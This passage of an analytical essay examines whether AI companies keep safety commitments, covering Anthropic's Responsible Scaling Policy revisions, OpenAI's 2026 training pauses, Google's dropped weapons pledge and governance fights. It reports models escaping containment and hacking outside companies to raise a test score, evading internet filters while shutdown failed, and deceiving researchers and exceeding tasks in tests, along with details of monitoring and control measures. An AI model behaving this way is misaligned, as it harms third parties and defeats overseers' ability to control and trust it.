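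ASL-3 is also the best evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did. To meet the standard's misuse requirements, the company built classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy, because doing so required cooperation from many teams with other priorities. Anthropic activated the protections as a precaution, while still unsure whether the model was dangerous enough to require them.

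### How version 3.0 works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even the best-resourced states couldn't steal it. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its own AI development and publish reports on its progress. It keeps its existing ASL-3 protections, and Williams and Freund agree that it did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

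Anthropic sets out its more detailed plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments". It will grade its progress in public and try not to weaken a goal just because it can't reach it. In February 2026, it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared its system with bounties run between April and September and completed the goal on 6 October. A goal without penalties can therefore produce results, although Anthropic chose this one, ran the comparison and graded itself.

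Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions.

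Anthropic could therefore report that the overall risk is unacceptably high and release a model anyway. Williams and Freund expect this to cause less public reaction than breaking a promise to pause would have. If they are right, the new policy reduces A, the audience cost, even if it gives outsiders more information.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A competitor-contingent commitment is a promise that applies only if rivals behave in a stated way or lag behind. Anthropic made three of them in an appendix to version 3.0.

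| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no rival will have one soon | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those rivals' overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
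| Strong evidence shows that a rival has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay in perhaps the most dangerous situation, where it and two rivals are close to building highly capable models, and one rival is careful while the other is reckless. Anthropic could continue development because it would have no significant lead and not every rival would be safe.

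Where the promises do require a delay, Anthropic should lose fairly little by waiting. A company with a four-month lead can spend those months on safety and still be level with its rivals. If every rival already has strong safeguards in place, Anthropic can match them and give up little of its competitive position. In terms of the earlier inequality, Anthropic has promised restraint where B, the gain from breaking the limit, is small. This makes the promises more credible but also less useful when competition is fiercest.

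Outsiders would also struggle to tell when they applied. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in one of these situations and will have to use its judgment. A rival's secret model could end Anthropic's lead without anyone outside either company knowing.

Two of the three promises also depend on the meaning of "highly capable", which Anthropic has revised. In February 2026, the term meant that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified the arithmetic. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold, so doubling the rate of progress would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic would compare the actual rate with the rate it would expect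 without significant help from AI.

In July Anthropic narrowed the threshold again. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to a threefold gain this year, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, because a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains. Under the July wording, the model still doesn't cross the threshold, because overall progress hasn't accelerated. The company explained that it wanted to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady rate might just continue. The new definition may be better, but it also means that the promises tied to the threshold take effect later.

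### Who can change the policy

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. The trust generally elects a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic must record the changes and publish the new text by the day it takes effect. It does not have to give advance notice, so critics may first learn of a change when it is already in force.

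At Anthropic, the two people who propose changes to the safety policy also decide whether a model satisfies it. The board could refuse a change, but the policy gives outsiders no vote, whereas a president who wants to amend a term limit needs the legislature's votes. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust but doesn't need its consent.

Version 3.0 gives the Trust more power over individual decisions than over the policy itself. If Anthropic wants to proceed largely because rivals' models are dangerous too, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. But the board could remove that requirement by consulting the Trust, without needing its approval. The board could change the powers the trustees gained in April 2026, including approval of outside reviewers, in the same way.

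### Anthropic's case for dropping the pledge

Anthropic's central argument is that the public cares about the total risk from AI, not the risk from one company. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful developer also loses influence over policy and the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Its pause could then make the world less safe.

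Anthropic's argument holds only if its influence on rivals is large, and nobody has measured that influence. Suppose five developers each contribute 2 percentage points of annual catastrophic risk, for a total of 10. If one pauses and the others don't change, the total falls to 8. But suppose the other four become less safe without its example to follow. If each one's risk rises to 2.75 points, the total is 11 and the pause has done harm. If each one's risk rises only to 2.25, the total is 9 and the pause has helped. The break-even figure is 2.5.

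There is some evidence that one company's policy can influence others. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that governments later drew on the same ideas. Amodei describes a more direct method in the November essay. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so.

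Anthropic also came to think that the old rules couldn't work as planned. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that it was high. A large laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and by the time such a study finished, more powerful models were available. A company that paused on such evidence might not persuade anyone else to stop.

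Security was another difficulty at the higher safety levels. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the next levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It said this would have undermined the policy's purpose, and that it preferred to restructure the rules openly before reaching those levels.

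Karnofsky also argues that the old policy gave Anthropic's staff a reason to conclude that a model had not crossed a high threshold, because admitting that it had might have forced the company to stop for years. This made their risk assessments less trustworthy. He thinks a target motivates people if they can reach it with effort, but otherwise encourages them to argue about definitions.

### What the critics answer

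Karnofsky had expected some readers to be upset that Anthropic was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast", and accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it was bound. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had said "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy did bind them. According to the critic, employees had cited the policy when defending Anthropic against the charge that it had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward. They had said that the policy, unlike that promise, was an explicit commitment to which outsiders should hold the company.

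Another critic wrote that people had relied on the promise to pause when making career decisions. Karnofsky accepted that such claims probably had some truth to them but was surprised that people had offered so few specifics about who had promised what. He couldn't recall encountering such promises firsthand, and said he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically. His earlier writing did discuss escape clauses. The critics have not produced a record of the conversations, but Karnofsky's concession about the impression Anthropic gave makes their account easier to believe.

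Other critics disputed the reasoning. One argued that a developer that speeds up to match a reckless rival is no longer cautious, so it can't justify speeding up by the need to keep a cautious developer in the lead. Anthropic could answer that it would still do more safety research than the rival. That may be true, but it is a much weaker claim than saying it would keep risk at an acceptable level.

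Williams and Freund worry that other companies may copy the weaker promise without copying the Risk Reports. They also think that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. In their view, it could also have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals. Still, they came to view the update more favourably than at first. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its constraints to a commitment it wouldn't keep.

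### Breach, revision or correction?

Nobody has shown that version 3.0 breached the written policy. Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy, and it made this revision openly. But if employees told outsiders that the policy would bind the company despite that right, Anthropic went back on those assurances even though it followed its own procedure.

Part of the revision seems to correct a bad rule. A company can't meet a security standard that nobody knows how to meet, and a threshold isn't much use if years of testing can't establish whether a model has crossed it.

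But the collective-action argument doesn't explain every change, because the old escape clause already covered reckless rivals. Anthropic could have kept the duty to pause and invoked the clause when it needed to, and it conceded in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". The rewrite shifted the burden of proof. Before, Anthropic needed evidence that a rival was careless to lower its safeguards. Now, unless it is clearly ahead, it has to match its rivals only if it has strong evidence that they are all careful. Because evidence about rivals is usually poor, the company will more often be free to proceed.

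Anthropic also removed an obligation just as it was losing confidence that the obligation didn't apply. On 10 February 2026, it said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, so it had not avoided the work altogether.

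By the standard set at the beginning, the promise to pause was not durable. Anthropic withdrew it before it had required a pause, partly for good reasons and partly because it expected that keeping it would soon mean giving up a lot. The same expectation led presidents to seek amendments to term limits before their last terms ended.

### OpenAI's clause and Google's weapons pledge

OpenAI kept its rule but added an exception. Its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if safeguards had brought the risk down to "medium" or below. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised that it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it would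 not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective.

This resembles the escape clause that Anthropic had adopted six months earlier, but OpenAI's trigger is easier to observe. OpenAI's clause requires a rival to release a system, whereas Anthropic's required only that a rival be about to cross a threshold. Outsiders can see a release, although they may disagree about whether the system's safeguards are comparable. OpenAI also promised to announce any adjustment, so using the clause quietly would be a breach. However, the least careful company in the industry can trigger the exception for OpenAI, whose looser rules may then make restraint harder for others.

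On 4 February 2025, Google deleted from its AI principles a list of applications it had said it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It had published the list in 2018, after thousands of its employees signed a letter protesting against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google also let the Maven contract lapse. James Manyika, a senior executive, and Demis Hassabis explained the deletion on Google's blog. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

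Google's new principles still promise human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. But readers could check the old list against Google's products and contracts, while they can only argue about whether a weapon meets the new standard. Google's change is also harder to defend as a correction than Anthropic's. Keeping the weapons pledge was technically possible, since Google could turn down work, but its leaders no longer wanted to keep it.

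### What the rewrites cost

Google's staff were the most visible enforcers of the pledge. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 people at Google DeepMind in London were trying to join a union, partly because Google had deleted the pledge and partly because of the company's links with the Israeli military. Staff pressure had helped to create the pledge in 2018, but this time it did not get the pledge restored.

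Customers and investors gave Google little reason to reconsider. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million, and gave similar ones to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell about 7 percent the day after Google dropped the pledge, but investors were reacting to slower growth in its cloud business and a plan to spend $75 billion on infrastructure. Alphabet had published its quarterly results on the same day as the new principles.

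OpenAI's clause attracted criticism but no obvious financial penalty. In October 2025, six months after the change, its employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, up from $300 billion that spring. The rise shows only that any objection from investors was too small to notice, not that they approved of the clause, because they had many other reasons to value OpenAI more highly.

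Williams and Freund report that Anthropic lost some trust, mostly among people who care about AI safety. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism from a community the company once counted as its closest ally. That could eventually make it harder to recruit safety researchers. Anthropic's finances show no comparable damage. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter, and that the company had raised $141 billion. Mowshowitz considered that growth disappointing but mainly blamed stronger competition and unpopular models.

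The law did not penalize Anthropic for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy either. One of the policy's critics pointed out that California and New York require large developers to have safety frameworks and follow them. A company could therefore face penalties for ignoring its framework, but it can reduce what it has to follow by rewriting the framework. Anthropic also sets out its statutory obligations in a separate document, so a change to the Responsible Scaling Policy need not affect them.

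Of these reactions, the criticism of Anthropic comes closest to an audience cost. It began before the company had released any model that the old policy would have stopped, so critics were objecting to the broken promise itself. At Google, it is harder to tell whether people objected to the broken pledge or to the military work, because some DeepMind staff had protested against military contracts in 2024, while the pledge was still in force. They might have objected just as strongly if Google had never promised anything.

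Public backlash for breaking a commitment deters a company only if the people objecting control something the company needs. Anthropic's critics can stop praising it and perhaps refuse to work for it, while its customers mostly want a better model. Investors are harder to predict. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company will not slow frontier AI development on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI can help build better AI. Yet Anthropic's shares rose when it delayed its next model in November 2026.

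## Do AI companies hold back when it costs them?

Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on 30 November 2026, the day Amodei revealed that the company had delayed training its next model, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) summarises in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't expect the delay to hurt the company much. If they were right, the delay is weak evidence of how Anthropic would act when restraint was expensive. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's repeated decisions to stop or slow work on its most advanced models between August and October.

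### What OpenAI stopped

Much of the work that OpenAI stopped was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| What OpenAI restricted | Reason given | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Work on its Astra model that fell short of new security rules | Astra might be able to carry out severe cyberattacks | From 7 August, until each piece of work met the rules |
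| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Astra results and a hack by OpenAI's own models in July | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | It wanted more evidence that models behaved as intended | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | A model escaped a restricted environment on 20 September | About a month at most |
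| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and failure to follow instructions in tests | Cancelled |

The limits on Astra came from a rule that OpenAI had written in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to reduce the risks of a model at the "High" danger level before releasing it. A model that reaches the "Critical" level must also have safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

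On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule this out for Astra. It announced the conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready, as the framework required.

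Like Anthropic's ASL-3 protections in 2025, this was a written limit that changed what a company did once it applied. OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold, and in its August announcements it did not invoke the clause that lets it adjust its requirements when a rival is careless. But the rule required safeguards rather than a halt, so work that met the new standard could continue. OpenAI also decided for itself whether the model had reached the threshold and which safeguards were good enough. An internal group advises on both questions, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, less than two months after the warning.

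OpenAI's two-week pause went further than the rule. In July, its models had broken out of a locked environment during a cybersecurity test and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score. Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning to strengthen its research environments and widen its monitoring, and that it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes this as a pause in some aspects of training, and OpenAI was still training and testing models on a smaller scale.

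### What the August pause cost

OpenAI described the new security work as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research" but put no figure on either. It did estimate that monitoring would add about 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored models. Over a year or more, this could cost the company more than a two-week pause, because the expense continues as long as the monitoring does.

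The pause also came at an awkward time for the business. Liu (2026) writes in the Chinese report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that OpenAI's revenue had grown 18 percent in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some investors were disappointed that it was growing much more slowly than Anthropic. But Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, so customers had little reason to notice it that month.

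OpenAI published the date and the reasons for its decision on Astra, but outsiders couldn't verify those reasons without independent access to the test results. Liu quotes online sceptics who wondered whether AI companies would start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly, since a run stopped for safety and a failed run look much the same from outside. Nobody has produced evidence that this happened in August.

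OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, didn't pause at first. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 14 August Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Less than three weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped some training too. The two leading companies had similar security failures within weeks of each other, which made it less likely that either would fall behind by pausing.

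### An escape and a cancelled model

OpenAI's new controls failed within about a month. On 20 September, an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and used it to contact an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it. In August, OpenAI had said it would expect staff to pause the activity behind its most serious alerts if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this was one of those alerts, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

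OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had validated its fixes and done more adversarial testing. It also abandoned the training run of the model that had escaped and planned a new one. On 23 October it announced that training had resumed with tighter security and no internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI says that during the pause it set its own models to attack the new defences, and they found ways to break out of hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

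While that pause was in force, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. It had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company cancelled the launch over safety concerns. In tests, the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a *New York Times* report that the model had failed to meet safety standards.

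Cancelling the model probably cost OpenAI less than it appears. The decision looks like the company's most expensive of the year because it wasted the money spent on training a finished or nearly finished model. But customers who want an assistant to work unsupervised have little use for one that ignores instructions and deceives them. OpenAI also still had a strong model to sell, GPT-6 Astra, which it had released only weeks earlier.

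### From a petition to a delay

The year's first declaration about slowing down was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, and explained that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories did not promise to stop any of their own work, and their employers made no commitments.

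The statement's signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to word it, so it was not a revolt by staff. Its main use was probably to help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate, which is why John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed it. In Fearon's model of protest, elections give citizens the same kind of shared signal. Schulman also wanted the laboratories to start designing the necessary mechanisms before the government got involved.

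By September the chief executives were saying much the same thing in their own names. Sacks challenged them to slow down without waiting for the government, which was a fair test because outsiders could observe whether they did. Amodei had already written that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed, which was one reason to expect limited results. Acting together had also become legally risky. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A company can delay its own model without that risk because it needs no agreement with a competitor.

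OpenAI suspended training within two weeks of the challenge, but it did so because of the escape. Anthropic has the better claim to have met the challenge. In his second essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently raised the standard of alignment and security it requires before training its next generation of models (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). It therefore delayed pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, and he was prepared to extend it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

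No published rule required Anthropic to wait in November, and nine months earlier it had withdrawn its duty to pause. It also did not publish the new standard in a form that would let outsiders judge when the company had met it. The delay is therefore good evidence that a company can choose to slow down, but not that a written commitment can make it do so. The delay was also unfinished in early December, so Anthropic could still cut it short.

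Amodei argues that six weeks matters a great deal when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it if its next model came out six weeks later. The delay may be shorter than that, because researchers can use the time to improve the training method or prepare later stages. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thought readers should also consider that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety.

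The other new measure is an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research that would make future models more capable. This is a first step towards Amodei's proposed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI models help to build better AI models. It is a more useful kind of promise than the pretraining delay because it will apply repeatedly and has a definite length. But Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and calling the measure an experiment makes it easy to end. The wait is also far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

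### How much time do these steps buy?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how much Anthropic's measures would delay two milestones (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The earlier one is a Superhuman AI Researcher, a system that would match the best humans at AI research and fully automate it. The later one is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate nearly all white-collar work.

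| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These figures are medians from very wide ranges of possible outcomes. The estimates for 14 days assume that the company keeps the waiting period throughout "takeoff", when AI increasingly speeds up its own development. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental model improvement, which he calls generous. Anthropic has promised less than either assumption requires, since its wait is an experiment and covers only models that advance the frontier. The world would also gain less time if a rival without a waiting period reached the milestones first.

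The later milestone is delayed more than the earlier one, probably because delays accumulate. If each model starts helping with research two weeks late, its successor arrives later, and the successor's own two-week delay adds to that.

By contrast, the six-week pretraining delay would, by the same model's estimate, postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, including work that will make the eventual training run more effective. On these figures, each week without pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by half a day at most, compared with about a week for each week of waiting before using a new AI model for research.

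Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because they are measuring different things. Six weeks may be expensive for a company racing to release a model and still make little difference to when AI becomes dangerous. The commercial cost is relevant to whether Anthropic will accept a sacrifice, while the forecast is relevant to whether there will be more time to prepare, although nobody has been able to check the forecast against events.

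Lifland's group also wants much more than Anthropic has offered. It believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would require a deal with China. It recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible to start negotiations. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A reader who agrees with him may see the 14-day wait as useful practice, and Lifland accepts that it has some value for that purpose.

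### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic's most expensive stand in 2026 was over how others used its models. Its work for the US Defense Department included intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, but its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the military's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". The department gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

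Defense officials argued that they had no plans to use Claude in either way, that the law already restricted such uses, and that a private supplier shouldn't be able to veto military decisions. Amodei refused the day before the deadline. He argued that AI could assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a picture of anyone's life, that the law hadn't caught up with this ability, and that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

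On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserved for businesses linked to foreign adversaries. The label threatened Anthropic's sales to every company that also worked for the military, and Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could reduce its revenue that year by billions of dollars. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said its contract ruled out the same two uses, though it accepted the "lawful use" language that Anthropic had rejected.

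Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under procurement law. After these rulings Anthropic could work with civilian agencies but could not get Pentagon contracts. Neither ruling finally decided whether the government had acted lawfully. Anthropic's leadership still signed the White House Accord with Trump in September, so the dispute did not end the company's relations with the administration.

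Anthropic's managers removed the company's duty to pause on 24 February, then defended its limit on military use two days later by refusing the Pentagon. That limit was easier to sustain partly because it mainly restricted someone else. Anthropic lost sales, but its researchers could still build whatever they wanted.

An outside opponent also solves the coordination problem. The Pentagon named the clause it wanted to remove and set a public deadline, so employees and customers would have known at the same moment if Anthropic had given in. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting the refusal, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart. Both p and A in the earlier inequality were unusually high. But when a company is tempted to shorten its own safety tests, there may be no deadline or opponent to draw anyone's attention.

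But the federal government can punish a company for keeping its promise, as it did here, and few businesses could afford to fight it. The limit on weapons may also be temporary. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because the technology wasn't ready, and that objection will weaken as models become more reliable. He did not oppose them in principle and accepted that they might one day be important for national defence.

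### Why they held back

Lack of readiness explains most of what OpenAI did. Its models had broken into other companies' systems, and it couldn't reliably contain the next ones. Continuing would have risked another hack, so OpenAI had less to gain from carrying on (a smaller B) than a company with a secure laboratory would have had. Lack of readiness explains less of Anthropic's delay. Anthropic also wanted better security and alignment before it started, but by its own account it could have begun training in November, with no known incident to deal with.

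Liability probably mattered to OpenAI as well, although there is no direct evidence of how much. Once a company knows that its agents can escape and do damage, anyone they harm afterwards can more easily argue that the company was careless. The July hack had already led to a Senate investigation. Fear of being sued would help explain why OpenAI's pauses followed incidents and ended once it had put new controls in place. It wouldn't explain why Anthropic defended its military contract terms, a dispute in which Anthropic itself sued.

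Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The chief executives made their September statements 51 days before the midterm elections, while Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause. This explains the statements well, as they required little of the companies. It is less convincing for Amodei's second essay, which asks for mandatory testing and wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws. Amodei also wants companies to stay liable for carelessness even if they comply with AI legislation, a position Mowshowitz (2026) supports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that simply feared regulation would be unlikely to ask for all of that, though a leading company may sometimes welcome rules that its smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

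The evidence for staff pressure is mixed. The July statement shows that many employees were worried, but several of their bosses also signed it, so it doesn't show that employees forced them to act. Staff pressure is more plausible in the Pentagon dispute, because Anthropic had recruited people partly on its reputation for responsible conduct, and giving in would have damaged that reputation.

That leaves principle, which is hard to separate from the other motives because a principled company would also worry about its staff, its reputation and its safety record. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite near-term harm to itself, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into its decision. The pretraining delay could be an example of the first, but only Anthropic knows how ready it was to begin. The refusal in February is a more convincing example. Anthropic had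 a working product, a willing customer and a clear warning of the consequences of refusing, and its leaders could have avoided the punishment by agreeing to change two clauses.

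## Do charters, profit caps and trustees bind a company for longer?

A company's managers can usually rewrite a safety policy, but they need other people's consent to change the company's legal form. An American corporation files a certificate of incorporation with a state, often Delaware, and its directors and shareholders must normally both approve any amendment. The certificate can also give holders of a special class of shares their own vote or veto. A nonprofit must also use its property for its charitable purpose, and the state's attorney general can sue if the directors don't.

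### OpenAI's profit cap and its promise to help a rival

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015. In April 2018 it published a statement of principles that it called a charter, though it was not part of the company's legal documents. In it, OpenAI warned that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, could become a race that left no time for safety. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

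Keeping this promise could mean giving up OpenAI's whole business. But no rival or regulator had a right to enforce the promise. OpenAI would decide whether the rival was careful enough and how close it was to success, and would work out the details case by case.

The limit on investors' profits had firmer legal backing. OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, so in March 2019 it created a company that could accept investment but remained under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors.

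*The Economist* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its terms so that this cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would reach about 620 times after ten years.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could dismiss the chief executive, and investors had no vote. On 17 November 2023 the board removed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (2026). Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

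OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman but couldn't run the company without its staff. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, which a long crisis would have put at risk. Álvaro Uribe had accepted the ruling when Colombia's Constitutional Court blocked his bid for a third term, but OpenAI's directors didn't get the similar cooperation they needed.

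They also gave employees little reason to support them. The board's public statement offered no example of what Altman had concealed. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said the following year that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If employees had known this at the time, they might have been less united, though they would still have had a financial reason to want Altman back.

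The episode is weaker evidence about safety decisions, because an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal. Employees might react differently if a board published alarming test results and blocked one model but kept the chief executive. Still, the directors' formal independence was not enough for them to win a dispute against staff and investors.

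The departing directors did obtain some concessions. Altman returned without a board seat and accepted the review. He regained his seat in March 2024, after the review concluded that his conduct did not require his removal.

### What the attorneys general kept

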